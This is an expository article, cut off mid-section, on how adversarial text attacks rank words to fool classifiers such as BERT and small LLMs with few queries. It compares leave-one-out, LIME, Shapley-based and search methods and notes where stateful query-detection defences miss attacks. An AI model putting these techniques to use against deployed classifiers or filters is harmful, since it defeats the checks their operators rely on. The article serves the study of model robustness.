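# Ranking words for adversarial text attacks without querying the target model

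## Word importance in text attacks, and what counts as query-free

An adversarial text is a text altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong, while its meaning stays the same to a human reader. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a software library for such attacks, gives an example. A sentiment classifier built on BERT, Google's pre-trained language model, labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" made the classifier label the sentence as negative with 100% confidence. The classifier under attack is called the target model, or in many papers the victim model. A query is one input sent to that model and the output it returns.

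In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) define an adversarial example as an altered text x′ that the target model labels differently from the original x and whose similarity to x stays above a set threshold. They add that people should still classify the altered text as before, and that it should read as natural, grammatical English.

Finding such a text is a large search problem. A 20-word sentence with 50 possible synonyms for each word has 51²⁰ versions, or roughly 10³⁴. An attacker therefore needs to decide which words to try first. Attackers usually use an importance ranking, which orders the words by how much changing each one should change the target model's output. Of the 16 published attacks that Morris and colleagues rebuilt in their library, eight work greedily down such a ranking. The others use genetic algorithms, beam search and similar methods.

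### Rank, then replace

TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, illustrates the two steps. The first step scores every word, sorts the words by score and drops stop words such as "the" and "when".

The second step starts with the highest-scoring word. TextFooler collects up to 50 near-synonyms from a set of word vectors, keeps those with the same part of speech, and discards any that change the meaning of the sentence too much. It sends each remaining version of the sentence to the target model. If any version changes the label, the attack keeps the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if it runs out of words before the label changes.

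A good ranking puts the influential words first, so the label changes after fewer replacements. This keeps the text closer to the original and reduces queries to the target model, both of which matter to the attacker.

### What the attacker can see

How an attacker ranks words depends on what information they can get from the target model. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model and its parameters, and can compute each word's influence from the gradients. Jin and colleagues call selecting important words trivial in that case.

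With score-based (or soft-label) access, the attacker can only send inputs, but receives the model's confidence in its labels. With hard-label access, the attacker receives only the predicted label. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that hard-label attacks are more practical, since most commercial interfaces do not return confidence scores.

An attacker may also have no access to the target model at all. They must then build the adversarial text on a substitute model of their own and rely on transfer, the tendency of text that fools one model to fool another.

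### The leave-one-out score

With score-based access, the simplest way to score a word is to take it out and see what happens. Write F_y(x) for the target model's confidence in label y, the label it gives to the full text x. The leave-one-out score of the word w_i is

I(w_i) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w_i)

TextFooler deletes the word, while other attacks replace it with a mask. *CRank* (Chen and Liu, 2021) gives an example that uses masks. The target model is a convolutional neural network trained on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and the text is "or doing last year's taxes with your ex-wife".

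| Words masked | Confidence in the original label | Fall from 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.96 | – |
| taxes | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| year's | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| ex-wife | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| taxes, year's | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| taxes, ex-wife | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Chen and Liu give the score of "year's" as 0.14, but the difference between 0.96 and 0.84 is 0.12. The order is "taxes", "year's", "ex-wife" with either score.

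The last two rows show the method's weakness. SST-2 has two labels, so the prediction changes once confidence falls below 0.5. An attacker who follows the ranking and may change only two words masks "taxes" and "year's", which lowers confidence to 0.62 and leaves the label unchanged. Masking "taxes" and "ex-wife" lowers it to 0.49 and flips the label, although "ex-wife" has the lowest score of the three.

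Together, "taxes" and "ex-wife" lower the model's confidence by 0.47, more than the 0.33 obtained by adding their separate effects. The pair "taxes" and "year's" lowers it by 0.34, less than the sum of 0.37, so these two words partly duplicate each other. A score computed one word at a time, with everything else left in place, misses both effects. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection in *PivotAttack* to newer attacks that score words independently. Their example is "It's hard to resist his enthusiasm", where the praise depends on "hard" and "resist" together.

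The example also shows why hard-label attackers need another method. Each of the three single-word masks leaves the confidence well above 0.5, so an attacker who receives only labels would get the same label three times and learn nothing about which word matters most.

### Where the queries go

Leave-one-out ranking requires n + 1 queries for a text of n words, one for the original and one for each word removed. The eight-word "taxes" sentence therefore takes nine queries. Replacing words then takes one query for each candidate the attacker tries, and the number of candidates depends on how many synonyms each word has and how many words must change.

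Jin and colleagues report the total number of queries TextFooler makes per text. Dividing n + 1 by that total roughly estimates the share of queries used for ranking. The estimate is rough because n is the average length of the texts in each dataset.

| Dataset | Average words | Ranking queries (n + 1) | Total against WordCNN (ranking share) | Total against BERT (ranking share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
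| MR (short film reviews) | 20 | 21 | 123 (17%) | 166 (13%) |
| AG's News (news items) | 43 | 44 | 228 (19%) | 357 (12%) |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 153 | 487 (31%) | 827 (19%) |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 215 | 216 | 524 (41%) | 1,134 (19%) |
| Fake (news articles) | 885 | 886 | 3,367 (26%) | 4,403 (20%) |

Against BERT, an equally good ranking that used no queries would save between an eighth and a fifth of the total. Against WordCNN, a simpler convolutional network, the saving on long reviews could reach two fifths. The share also depends on how many queries the replacement step uses. Chen and Liu tested attacks that use one query for each word they try to change, instead of working through a list of synonyms. Their leave-one-out baseline needed 23 queries on average for SST-2 sentences of 17 words, and ranking accounts for about 18 of those. Savings from query-free rankings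 are therefore hard to compare between papers unless the replacement steps match.

The queries used for ranking matter much more when the attacker has a strict query limit. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran TextFooler against BERT with a limit of 100 queries per text. TextFooler succeeded on 47.1% of the MR reviews but only 7.1% of the IMDB reviews. An average IMDB review has 215 words, so the attacker runs out of queries before ranking them all.

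### Why attackers want few queries

Such budgets reflect practical limits. Guo and colleagues note that queries cost money and that many similar inputs can expose the attacker. *No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds usage limits, citing a cap of 50 messages a day on OpenAI's o1-mini model. At that rate, the 1,134 queries TextFooler needs for an average IMDB review would take 23 days.

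The risk of detection is a less certain reason to limit queries than price and rate limits, at least for text. The defence in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) compares each query with earlier ones and flags runs of very similar inputs. Leave-one-out ranking produces such a run because it sends n copies of a text, each differing from the original by one word. But *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that these defences may also flag harmless series, such as stills from a security camera, and that some attacks get past Blacklight, a defence that compares fingerprints of queries. According to *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (2024), defences that monitor the number of queries do not detect word-level attacks that make about a thousand queries.

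### Three meanings of "query-free"

Authors who claim to attack without queries can mean quite different things, depending on which queries they count. It helps to write the full cost per text as

P/m + R + S

where P is the number of preparation queries (those made before the attack, to train a ranker or collect statistics), m is the number of texts that share the benefit of that preparation, R is the number of queries spent on ranking the words of the text at hand, and S is the number spent on replacing them.

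The most modest claim is that R is zero. *Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020) ranks words using a substitute model trained on a different dataset, then queries the target model about each replacement, as TextFooler does. Against BERT on IMDB, this lowered the average number of queries from 980.5 to 873.5. The saving of 107 is about half the number of queries needed to rank the words in an average review, partly because the attack had to change more words (22 on average, against 18.7). VIWHard, a hard-label attack, also belongs here, since *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) describes VIWHard's ranker as trained on a local model, without queries to the target. An attacker who avoids only the ranking queries still sends the target model hundreds of near-copies of one text, so the saving does little against a defence that looks for similar inputs.

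Some methods come close to query-free ranking. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) uses a separate attention model to score all the words in one pass, but its final ranking also depends on the effect of replacing words, which the attacker measures on the target model. R is therefore smaller but not zero.

A different claim is that the attacker sends no queries while ranking a given text but has sent many beforehand, so R is zero but P is not. Chen and Liu's method fits this description for words it has already scored, because it reuses each score wherever the word reappears. In *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks using Target Information*, Hossam, Le and colleagues (2021) give up the full independence of their earlier ranker and use the target model's outputs, which they say takes "a limited overhead of additional queries".

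Whether preparation reduces the total number of queries depends on m, the number of texts attacked. Suppose an attacker uses 10,000 queries to prepare and gets rankings as good as leave-one-out. For 20-word sentences, each attack saves 21 queries, so the attacker makes up for the preparation after 477 texts. For 215-word reviews, it takes 47 texts. Someone who wants to alter a single message would use far fewer queries by ranking its words directly. An average that covers only R and S omits the preparation queries, so it doesn't show these differences.

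The strongest claim is that the attacker never has contact with the target model, so P, R and S are all zero. Wang and colleagues make this claim for their attack, VDBA, which starts with only the texts to be altered. They cluster these texts, train substitute models to tell the clusters apart, and use the substitutes to choose every replacement. They contrast VDBA with ordinary transfer attacks, which they say depend on a substitute trained on the target model's own training data. An attack that makes no queries can still require extensive access to data.

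SEP-Attack, by Liu and colleagues, comes close to the no-contact case. It ranks and replaces words using only substitute models, so the target's answers don't guide the search. But the attacker may then submit up to ten finished texts, and the attack counts as a success if any of them fools the target model. Each submission is still a query, and being allowed ten gives SEP-Attack an advantage over a method that must commit to a single text.

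### Measures of success and cost

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the target model misclassifies after the attack. Chen and colleagues therefore send each original text to the target model first and skip it if the predicted label is wrong. This check is part of the experiment, and an attacker who cannot query the model could not make it.

After-attack accuracy is the target model's accuracy on the same set of texts once the attacker has finished with them, so lower is better for the attacker. When the attack leaves misclassified texts alone, one measure converts into the other:

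attack success rate = (original accuracy − after-attack accuracy) / original accuracy

Jin and colleagues reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6%, a success rate of 85%. This rate is easy to confuse with what Hossam and colleagues call the "attack rate", which is the difference between the two accuracies and would be 77.3 percentage points here.

The perturbation rate is the share of a text's words that the attack changes. Changing "taxes" and "ex-wife" in the eight-word sentence gives a rate of 25%. Chen and colleagues average the rate over successful attacks only, so a method that succeeds only on easy texts can have a lower average than one that also succeeds on hard texts.

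The average number of queries needs the most care because papers define it differently. Chen and Liu count the queries needed for one successful adversarial example, whereas Jin and colleagues count the queries the attack makes to the target model, whether or not it succeeds. Implementations also differ. For TextFooler against BERT on IMDB, Jin and colleagues report 1,134 queries, while Hossam and colleagues, who use the same attack as a baseline, report 980.5. This gap of about 150 is larger than Explain2Attack's reduction of 107, so comparing query counts means little unless both come from the same experiment.

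## Rankings obtained by querying the target model

### Scores from confidence

Attackers who can see confidence scores have ranked words in much the same way since 2018, by measuring how much the model's confidence depends on each word. DeepWordBug (2018), TextFooler (2019), BERT-Attack (2020) and BAE (2020) all do this. DeepWordBug then misspells the words it selects, while BERT-Attack and BAE use BERT to suggest replacements. TextFooler and BERT-Attack use the leave-one-out score, though BERT-Attack masks the word instead of deleting it so that the text keeps its length.

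TextFooler adds a second term when deleting a word changes the predicted label from y to some other label z:

I(w_i) = [F_y(x) − F_y(x without w_i)] + [F_z(x without w_i) − F_z(x)]

When deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the new label's gain in confidence to the old label's loss. With only two labels, this cannot change the ranking. The two confidences add up to 1, so the gain equals the loss and the score doubles, but a word that flips the label already causes a larger loss than any word that doesn't. With three or more labels, the ranking can change. Suppose a model gives the original label a confidence of 0.50 and two other labels 0.25 each. Deleting word A lowers the original label to 0.40 and raises one of the others to 0.45, which flips the prediction. Deleting word B lowers the original label to 0.38 and raises the others to 0.31 each, so the prediction stays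 the same. B causes the larger loss (0.12 against 0.10), but TextFooler ranks A first because it adds the new label's gain of 0.20, giving A a score of 0.30.

A word can matter a great deal to the model and still have no synonym that would do any damage. PWWS (short for "probability weighted word saliency"), which Ren and colleagues published in 2019, allows for this by multiplying two quantities:

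S_i = F_y(x) − F_y(x with w_i masked)

G_i = F_y(x) − F_y(x with w_i replaced by its best synonym)

H_i = G_i · exp(S_i) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

S_i is the word's saliency, and the best synonym is the one that lowers confidence most. The fraction is a softmax that turns the saliencies into weights that add up to 1. Because saliencies are differences between probabilities, these weights tend to be close together. In the earlier example, masking "taxes" lowered confidence by 0.25 and masking "ex-wife" lowered it by 0.08, so the weight of "taxes" is only exp(0.17) ≈ 1.19 times that of "ex-wife". If the best synonym for "ex-wife" lowered confidence 20% more than the best one for "taxes", "ex-wife" would rank higher. The order therefore depends mostly on how much the synonyms lower confidence, and the attacker has to test all of them before ranking any words. Ranking n words with k synonyms each takes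 1 + n(1 + k) queries.

In *LimeAttack*, a paper on their own hard-label attack, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) measured how many queries these methods use in practice. They attacked MR film reviews with no query limit and counted an attack as successful only if it changed less than 10% of the words.

| Attack | Access | Success against CNN | Queries | Success against BERT | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
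| BERT-Attack | scores | 46.3% | 28 | 35.0% | 29 |
| TextFooler | scores | 60.9% | 52 | 46.5% | 51 |
| PWWS | scores | 62.4% | 144 | – | – |
| LimeAttack | labels | 62.5% | 269 | 47.6% | 821 |

The reviews average 18 words, so a leave-one-out ranking takes about 19 queries, two thirds of BERT-Attack's total. After computing the saliency scores, PWWS has about 125 queries left, or roughly seven per word. The 10% limit allows only one replacement in an 18-word review, so a ranking does well on these figures mainly by putting the right word first.

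Their figures for AG's News are harder to trust. TextFooler averages 43.7 queries against the CNN on items of 43 words, which is too few to score every word and then try replacements, unless the implementation skips stop words when ranking. The results for PWWS against two different models are identical to the last digit.

### Why labels alone are not enough

With hard-label access, a leave-one-out ranking usually scores every word zero because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, deleting one word hardly ever flips the label.

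Hard-label attacks such as HLBB (2021) and TextHoaxer (2022) did not rank words. They replaced words at random until the label flipped, then used their remaining queries to bring the text closer to the original. This can take many queries, and a poor starting point limits the result.

*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) learns word importance during that second stage. Changing a few words in a text that already fools the model often restores the correct label, so labels are more informative near such a text than near the original. The attack keeps a table of weights with one row for each position in the text. Each row has an entry for the original word and for each of four synonyms. The weights start at zero, and the sum of a row is the importance of that position.

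At each step, the attack picks up to five of the changed words, favouring positions with low importance. It swaps each one for the original word or another synonym and queries the target model once:

- If the label is still wrong, each new word gains 0.5 and each word it replaced loses 1. The importance of those positions falls by 0.5.
- If the correct label returns, each new word loses 0.5 and each word it replaced gains 1. The importance of those positions rises by 0.5, and the attack keeps the previous text.

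The attack picks a position with probability proportional to 1 − σ(row total), where σ is the logistic function. After one such update, this quantity is 0.62 for a position that proved unimportant and 0.38 for one that proved important, so the attack is about 1.6 times as likely to return to the unimportant one. Every word swapped in the same step gets the same reward, so an unimportant word can look important if the attack swapped it along with an important one. Only further queries can distinguish the two.

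In the 2022 tests, TextHacker had 2,000 queries per text and could change up to 25% of the words. It succeeded on 81.5% of IMDB reviews against BERT and changed 3.4% of the words. HLBB succeeded on 77.0% and TextHoaxer on 78.8%. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight table but kept the rest of the search, success fell only to 79.6%, but the share of words changed rose to 6.2%. The learned importance mostly helped the attack undo unnecessary changes. It could not help find the first misclassified text because the table is still empty at that stage.

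Another test, on textual entailment, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, allowed 500 queries per text. TextHacker succeeded on 68% to 70% of texts across three datasets, about ten points or more above HLBB.

### Fitting a linear model to labels

LimeAttack gives a hard-label attacker a ranking before the first replacement. It uses LIME, a method for explaining a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it. The attack makes n versions of an n-word text, each with some words masked at random, and collects the target model's label for each. It then fits a linear model to those labels:

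g(v) = θ_0 + θ_1v_1 + … + θ_nv_n

Here v_i is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is masked. The coefficient θ_i is the word's importance. The fit minimises the weighted squared error between the linear model and the labels, plus a penalty for many non-zero coefficients.

Masking several words at once makes the label more likely to flip. In the "taxes" example, no single mask flipped the label. Masking "taxes" and "ex-wife" together did, but masking "taxes" and "year's" did not. A linear model fitted to those two labels would rank "ex-wife" above "year's", which reverses the leave-one-out order and is more useful to the attacker.

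The ranking takes n queries, about the same as leave-one-out, but it is much less precise. The fit estimates n + 1 coefficients from n labels, so many rankings can fit the data equally well, and the choice among them depends on the penalty. LIME normally reduces this problem by giving more weight to versions close to the original text, but the formula that Zhu and colleagues print gives all versions nearly the same weight. It computes the weight as exp(−d²/σ²) with σ = 25 and uses cosine similarity, which is at most 1, as the distance d, so every weight lies between 0.998 and 1.

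The ranking still improved the attack. With a budget of 1,000 queries against BERT, LimeAttack succeeded on 39.3% of MR reviews, compared with 30.1% when it chose words at random. On SST-2 the rates were 36.5% and 32.1%. More elaborate ways of estimating importance made little difference when queries were scarce. Replacing LIME with SHAP, an explanation method based on Shapley values, changed the success rate against the CNN on MR from 49.9% to 49.7% at 100 queries. At 2,000 queries, the rate was 59.4% with LIME and 61.2% with SHAP.

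LimeAttack's lead over other hard-label attacks was small in the 2023 tests. With 100 queries per text and the same 10% limit on changes, it succeeded against BERT on 29.2% of MR reviews and 14.6% of AG's News items. The best of four other attacks reached 27.0% and 13.7%.

Ranking the words first can also waste queries. One text from Yahoo, a dataset of questions and answers, has 36 words and is about the meaning of "suicide" in basketball. Three attacks that start with random replacements fooled the target model after six queries by changing the word "basketball". LimeAttack changed the same word but needed 39 queries, nearly all of them for the ranking. The average Yahoo text has 151 words, so a full LIME ranking would not finish within a budget of 100 queries.

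### Searching by halves

When confidence scores are available, an attacker can also save queries by not scoring every word. BinarySelect, which Ghosh and Rusert published in 2025, splits the text in half and queries the target model with each half removed. It then splits the half whose removal lowers confidence more, and repeats the process until one word is left.

For a 215-word review, this takes about eight rounds of two queries, plus one for the original text, for a total of 17. Leave-one-out takes 216 queries but ranks every word, whereas those 17 find only one. If each further word needs another 16 queries, BinarySelect uses more queries than leave-one-out once the attack has to change 14 words, or about 6% of the review. The search can also miss an important word if the other words in its half matter little.

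In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) tried to keep the savings without these drawbacks. Their Hybrid Select splits the text into N parts instead of two and keeps splitting the most influential part. Once that part is no longer than 10% of the text, the method scores its words one at a time. With N = 3, nine queries narrow a 215-word review to about 72, then 24, then 8 words, and scoring those eight words takes eight more queries. A sentence-level version makes the first split at sentence boundaries.

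The table gives their results against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with N = 3 for both hybrid methods. "Greedy" is the usual leave-one-out ranking. The query counts are averages over successful attacks, with success rates in brackets.

| Dataset | Average words | Greedy | BinarySelect | Hybrid | Sentence-level hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 215 | 425 (99%) | 484 (98%) | 392 (98%) | 362 (98%) |
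| Yelp | 157 | 329 (98%) | 400 (97%) | 346 (98%) | 319 (97%) |
| AG News | 43 | 153 (73%) | 153 (73%) | 138 (72%) | 164 (73%) |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 20 | 50 (78%) | 54 (78%) | 38 (77%) | 38 (77%) |

BinarySelect never beats the greedy ranking here, and on long reviews it needs considerably more queries. The paper illustrates its headline saving of up to 25.82% with a fall from 484 queries to 362 on IMDB, but the 484 is BinarySelect's count. The greedy ranking needed 425, so the saving over it is 15%.

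The saving also varies between target models. On IMDB, the sentence-level method with N = 3 cut the number of queries against GPT-2 from 593 to 443, but raised it from 430 to 454 against Llama 3. Belde and colleagues expected longer texts to benefit most, yet the largest proportional saving against DistilBERT was on the short Rotten Tomatoes reviews. The sentence-level result there looks unusual, because the method needed more queries than greedy selection against each of the other four models tested on that dataset.

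The success rate usually stays within a percentage point or two of the greedy method's, but against T5 on Yelp, greedy selection succeeded on 74% of texts with 525 queries, while Hybrid Select with N = 3 succeeded on 69% with 543. A more consistent drawback is that the attack changes more words. On IMDB against DistilBERT, the share of words changed rose from 7% with greedy selection to 9% with the sentence-level method, or about four extra words in an average review.

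Dynamic Select, from the same paper, chooses N according to the length of the text. The attacker first runs attacks on a separate set of texts and records which N needs the fewest queries in each of five length ranges. The reported averages exclude these preparation queries. On IMDB against DistilBERT, the method still needed 456 queries per successful attack, more than the greedy ranking.

### Hard-label attacks since 2025

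PivotAttack, the March 2026 attack by Liang and colleagues, looks for groups of words instead of scoring each word separately. It measures how well a group S holds the prediction in place:

p_S = the probability that the label stays the same when the words in S remain and the attack randomly masks others

The attack starts with an empty group and repeatedly adds the word that gives the highest p_S, until p_S exceeds a set threshold with enough confidence. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", it first picks "great". Keeping only "great" does not preserve the label reliably enough, so it adds "character" and stops. It then replaces words in the group with synonyms. If queries remain, it moves on to the other words in order of their estimated scores.

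Estimating these probabilities from labels takes many queries. PivotAttack treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which each query goes to the candidate group where another answer would be most useful, but confidence still builds slowly. For the simplest bound in the paper, suppose every masked version keeps its label and the attacker accepts a 5% risk of error. The lower bound on the probability after N queries is then exp(−3.0/N), so it takes 59 queries to reach 0.95. Liang and colleagues therefore limit the search to part of the query budget and use the best group found when that part runs out.

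With 100 queries per text, PivotAttack succeeded against BERT on 47.5% of MR reviews, compared with 40.1% for LimeAttack and 38.5% for TextHacker. Against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small LLM, the figures were 32.1%, 30.0% and 29.6%. Against an LSTM, an older type of neural network, choosing the group of words at random lowered PivotAttack's success rate on MR from 50.6% to 46%, so finding the right words helps.

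Liang and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to the way the attack handles combinations of words, but their results offer limited support for this. Successful attacks on BERT changed 5.9% of the words on MR, or about one word in an 18-word review, and 1.0% on Yelp, or between one and two words. Many of these attacks must have succeeded by changing a single word, where finding a good combination matters less.

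According to Chen and colleagues, VIWHard (2025) ranks words with a locally trained discriminator. Liang and colleagues also describe it as using a local surrogate (a substitute model), so its ranking appears not to use the target model's outputs. The two papers share two authors, so their accounts are not independent. Neither explains how VIWHard's developers obtained the surrogate. If they trained it on the target's outputs, the queries used to collect those outputs would count as preparation queries.

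The rest of VIWHard does query the target. A masked language model suggests replacements that fit the context, and a genetic algorithm searches for a combination that changes the label. Liang and colleagues tested it against BERT with a budget of 100 queries, and it succeeded on 39.0% of Yahoo texts and 36.3% of MR reviews. LimeAttack did worse on Yahoo (36.6%) and better on MR (40.1%), which is consistent with its ranking using more of the budget on longer texts.

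LBA, the 2026 attack by Guo and colleagues, builds an approximate distribution of good adversarial texts, samples from it, and updates it using the target model's outputs. These outputs therefore guide which combinations of words the attack tries next. LBA does not work through positions in a fixed order, and it has no separate ranking stage whose queries could be counted.

OASIS has no word ranking of its own, so any useful information about word importance comes from the three existing attacks it runs in sequence: HQAAttack, VIWHard and TextHacker. The attacks share a limit of 1,000 queries. HQAAttack refines an altered text that already fools the model. If HQAAttack fails, VIWHard starts again from the original text with the remaining queries, followed by TextHacker. Chen and colleagues chose the sequence once, using a local BERT model and 100 MR reviews. On SST-2 against fine-tuned Qwen2.5,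 the sequence succeeded on 42.0% of texts, compared with 37.5% for HQAAttack alone.

Whether ranking words first helps seems to depend on the query budget. When Liang and colleagues attacked DistilBERT on Yelp with 100 queries, LimeAttack succeeded on 8.0% of texts and TextHoaxer, which starts from random replacements, on 7.0%. With 1,000 queries, Chen and colleagues found success rates of 19.0% for LimeAttack and 63.8% for TextHoaxer. A larger budget lets TextHoaxer improve on a poor starting point.

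The experiments differ in other ways too. Chen and colleagues rejected texts whose meaning differed too much from the original, and TextHoaxer takes similarity into account during its search. In Zhu and colleagues' 2023 tests with 1,000 queries, LimeAttack's success rates were close to those of its rivals. On Yahoo against BERT, it reached 66.0%, while the others ranged from 62.2% to 67.2%. Results also depend on the target model. Against Qwen2.5 without fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues found that LimeAttack reached 38.3% on Yelp and TextHoaxer 9.5%, also with 1,000 queries.

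## The Shapley value as a measure of word importance

The leave-one-out score measures a word's effect when every other word of the text is in place, whereas the Shapley value averages the word's effect over every possible subset of the other words. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who work together should share what they produce. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

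### Words as players

To rank the words of a text this way, treat its n words as players. A value function v gives the worth of every subset S of the words. A common choice is a model's confidence in the original label when it sees only the words in S, minus its confidence when it sees none of them. Adding word i to S changes the worth by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is the word's marginal contribution to S. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these contributions:

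φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

N is the set of all the words. The fraction is the share of the n! possible orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. φ_i is therefore the average change from adding word i when the words are added to the text one at a time in a random order.

In an invented film review, only the words "dull", "tedious" and "slow" affect a model's confidence that the review is negative. Without them, that confidence is 0.35. Adding either "dull" or "tedious" alone raises it by 0.40, but adding both raises it by only 0.45 because they largely duplicate each other. Adding "slow" raises it by 0.10, regardless of which other words are present. All three words together raise the confidence by 0.55, to 0.90.

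Three words can be added in six orders. In three of them, "dull" comes before "tedious" and adds 0.40. In the other three, it comes after "tedious" and adds 0.05. The Shapley value of "dull" is the average over the six orders, 0.225.

| Word | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.05 | 0.225 |
| tedious | 0.05 | 0.225 |
| slow | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The two methods give opposite rankings. Leave-one-out scores "dull" and "tedious" low because each covers for the other when it is missing.

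### The axioms

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it satisfies four conditions, or axioms, which Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods*, set out for language models:

- Efficiency: the values of all the words add up to v(N) − v(∅), the worth of the full text minus that of the empty one. In the example they add up to 0.55, while the leave-one-out scores add up to only 0.20.
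- Symmetry: two words that make the same contribution to every set have the same value, as "dull" and "tedious" do.
- Dummy: a word that adds nothing to any set has a value of zero. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, state a broader version, in which a player that adds the same amount to every set receives that amount. "Slow" is such a word.
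- Linearity: if one adds two value functions together, each word's value is the sum of its values under the two.

No other method satisfies all four axioms. Any value function can be written as a sum of simple games, each with a set T and a number c, in which a set of words is worth c if it contains all of T and zero otherwise. By the dummy axiom, words outside T get zero. By symmetry and efficiency, the words inside T share c equally, so each gets c/|T|. By linearity, a word's total value is the sum of its values in the simple games. The review's value function is the sum of four such games, with c equal to 0.40 for "dull", 0.40 for "tedious", 0.10 for "slow", and −0.35 for "dull" and "tedious" as a pair. The value of "dull" is therefore 0.40 − 0.35/2 = 0.225, as before.

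Shapley's own list had three axioms because his version of efficiency also covered dummy players, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value*. Although the axioms describe how a method should behave across all games, they also determine the Shapley value for an attacker who has only one text and one value function. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms fix a game's value even when applied only to its subgames (the same game with fewer players) and to sums and differences of those subgames.

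### The Banzhaf index

The Banzhaf index drops the random order and gives every subset the same weight:

β_i = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

*Game-theoretic Vocabulary Selection via the Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Patel, Garnelo and colleagues, 2021) describes the Banzhaf index as a player's expected contribution when each of the other players has an even chance of taking part. The Shapley value instead gives each size of subset the same total weight. In a 20-word sentence, the case that leave-one-out tests, where all the other words are present, makes up 1/20 of a word's Shapley value but only 1/524,288 of its Banzhaf index. The Banzhaf index mostly reflects texts with about half their words missing, which may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

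In the review, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index both give 0.225, 0.225 and 0.10. They differ only when three or more words interact. Suppose a three-word phrase is worth 0.60 when complete and nothing otherwise. Each word then has a Shapley value of 0.20 and a Banzhaf index of 0.15. The Banzhaf figures add up to 0.45 rather than 0.60, so the index fails the efficiency axiom, but this matters little to an attacker who only needs to rank the words.

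### Fair credit and useful rankings

Suppose the attacker deletes words from the review and the label changes once confidence falls below 0.5. If the attacker can delete only one word, the leave-one-out ranking leads them to delete "slow", which lowers confidence by 0.10. The Shapley ranking leads them to delete "dull" or "tedious", which lowers it by only 0.05. No ranking can beat leave-one-out for a single deletion, because its scores are the drops in confidence from deleting each word alone.

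An attacker who deletes two words using the leave-one-out ranking removes "slow" and one of the other words, which lowers confidence by 0.15 to 0.75. Using the Shapley ranking, the attacker removes "dull" and "tedious", which lowers confidence by 0.45 to 0.45 and changes the label. Recomputing the leave-one-out scores after the first deletion wouldn't help, because deleting either remaining word would still lower confidence by only 0.05.

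The Shapley ranking doesn't always beat leave-one-out with a larger budget, though. Suppose the review instead contains "dull", "tedious" and "dreary", any one of which raises confidence by the full 0.45, as well as "slow" and "long", which add 0.10 each. The Shapley values are 0.15 for each of the three synonyms and 0.10 for each of the other two words. With two deletions, an attacker who follows the Shapley ranking removes two synonyms, and confidence doesn't fall because the third is still there. Leave-one-out removes "slow" and "long", which lowers confidence by 0.20. The Shapley ranking does better only at three deletions, where it lowers confidence by 0.45, compared with 0.20 for leave-one-out.

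Dividing credit fairly is therefore a different task from ordering words for an attack. The Shapley value splits the credit for shared evidence among the words that provide it, but the attacker may have to remove all of them to benefit. Many successful attacks on short reviews change a single word, which favours leave-one-out if the attacker can make the queries it requires.

A value function that describes the attack itself brings the two tasks closer. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) defines the worth of a set of features as the number of adversarial examples that become impossible when those features cannot change. In a three-feature example, changing features 1 and 2 gives one adversarial example, changing 1 and 3 gives four, and changing 2 and 3 gives two. The Shapley values of features 1, 2 and 3 are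 5/6, 1/2 and 1. Feature 3 ranks first because six of the seven adversarial examples involve it.

Huang and colleagues argue that SHAP, which uses the model's expected output as its value function, can miss features of this kind. In one record from a dataset on reoffending, SHAP gave almost no weight to whether the person was married, although their score for that feature was clearly above zero. However, their method is slow. For boosted trees on one dataset, it took hundreds of thousands of times as long as SHAP. They tested it on tabular data, with models much simpler than BERT.

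Wang, Lin and colleagues apply a similar approach to images. They measure the worth of a set of image regions by the size of the perturbation needed to fool the model when only those regions may change. Computing either kind of value requires finding adversarial examples for many subsets, so these methods are better suited to explaining attacks than to preparing them.

### Pairs, phrases and links

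For pairs of words, the Shapley interaction index measures what single-word scores leave out. It averages the following quantity over all sets S that contain neither word, with weights like those of the Shapley value:

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

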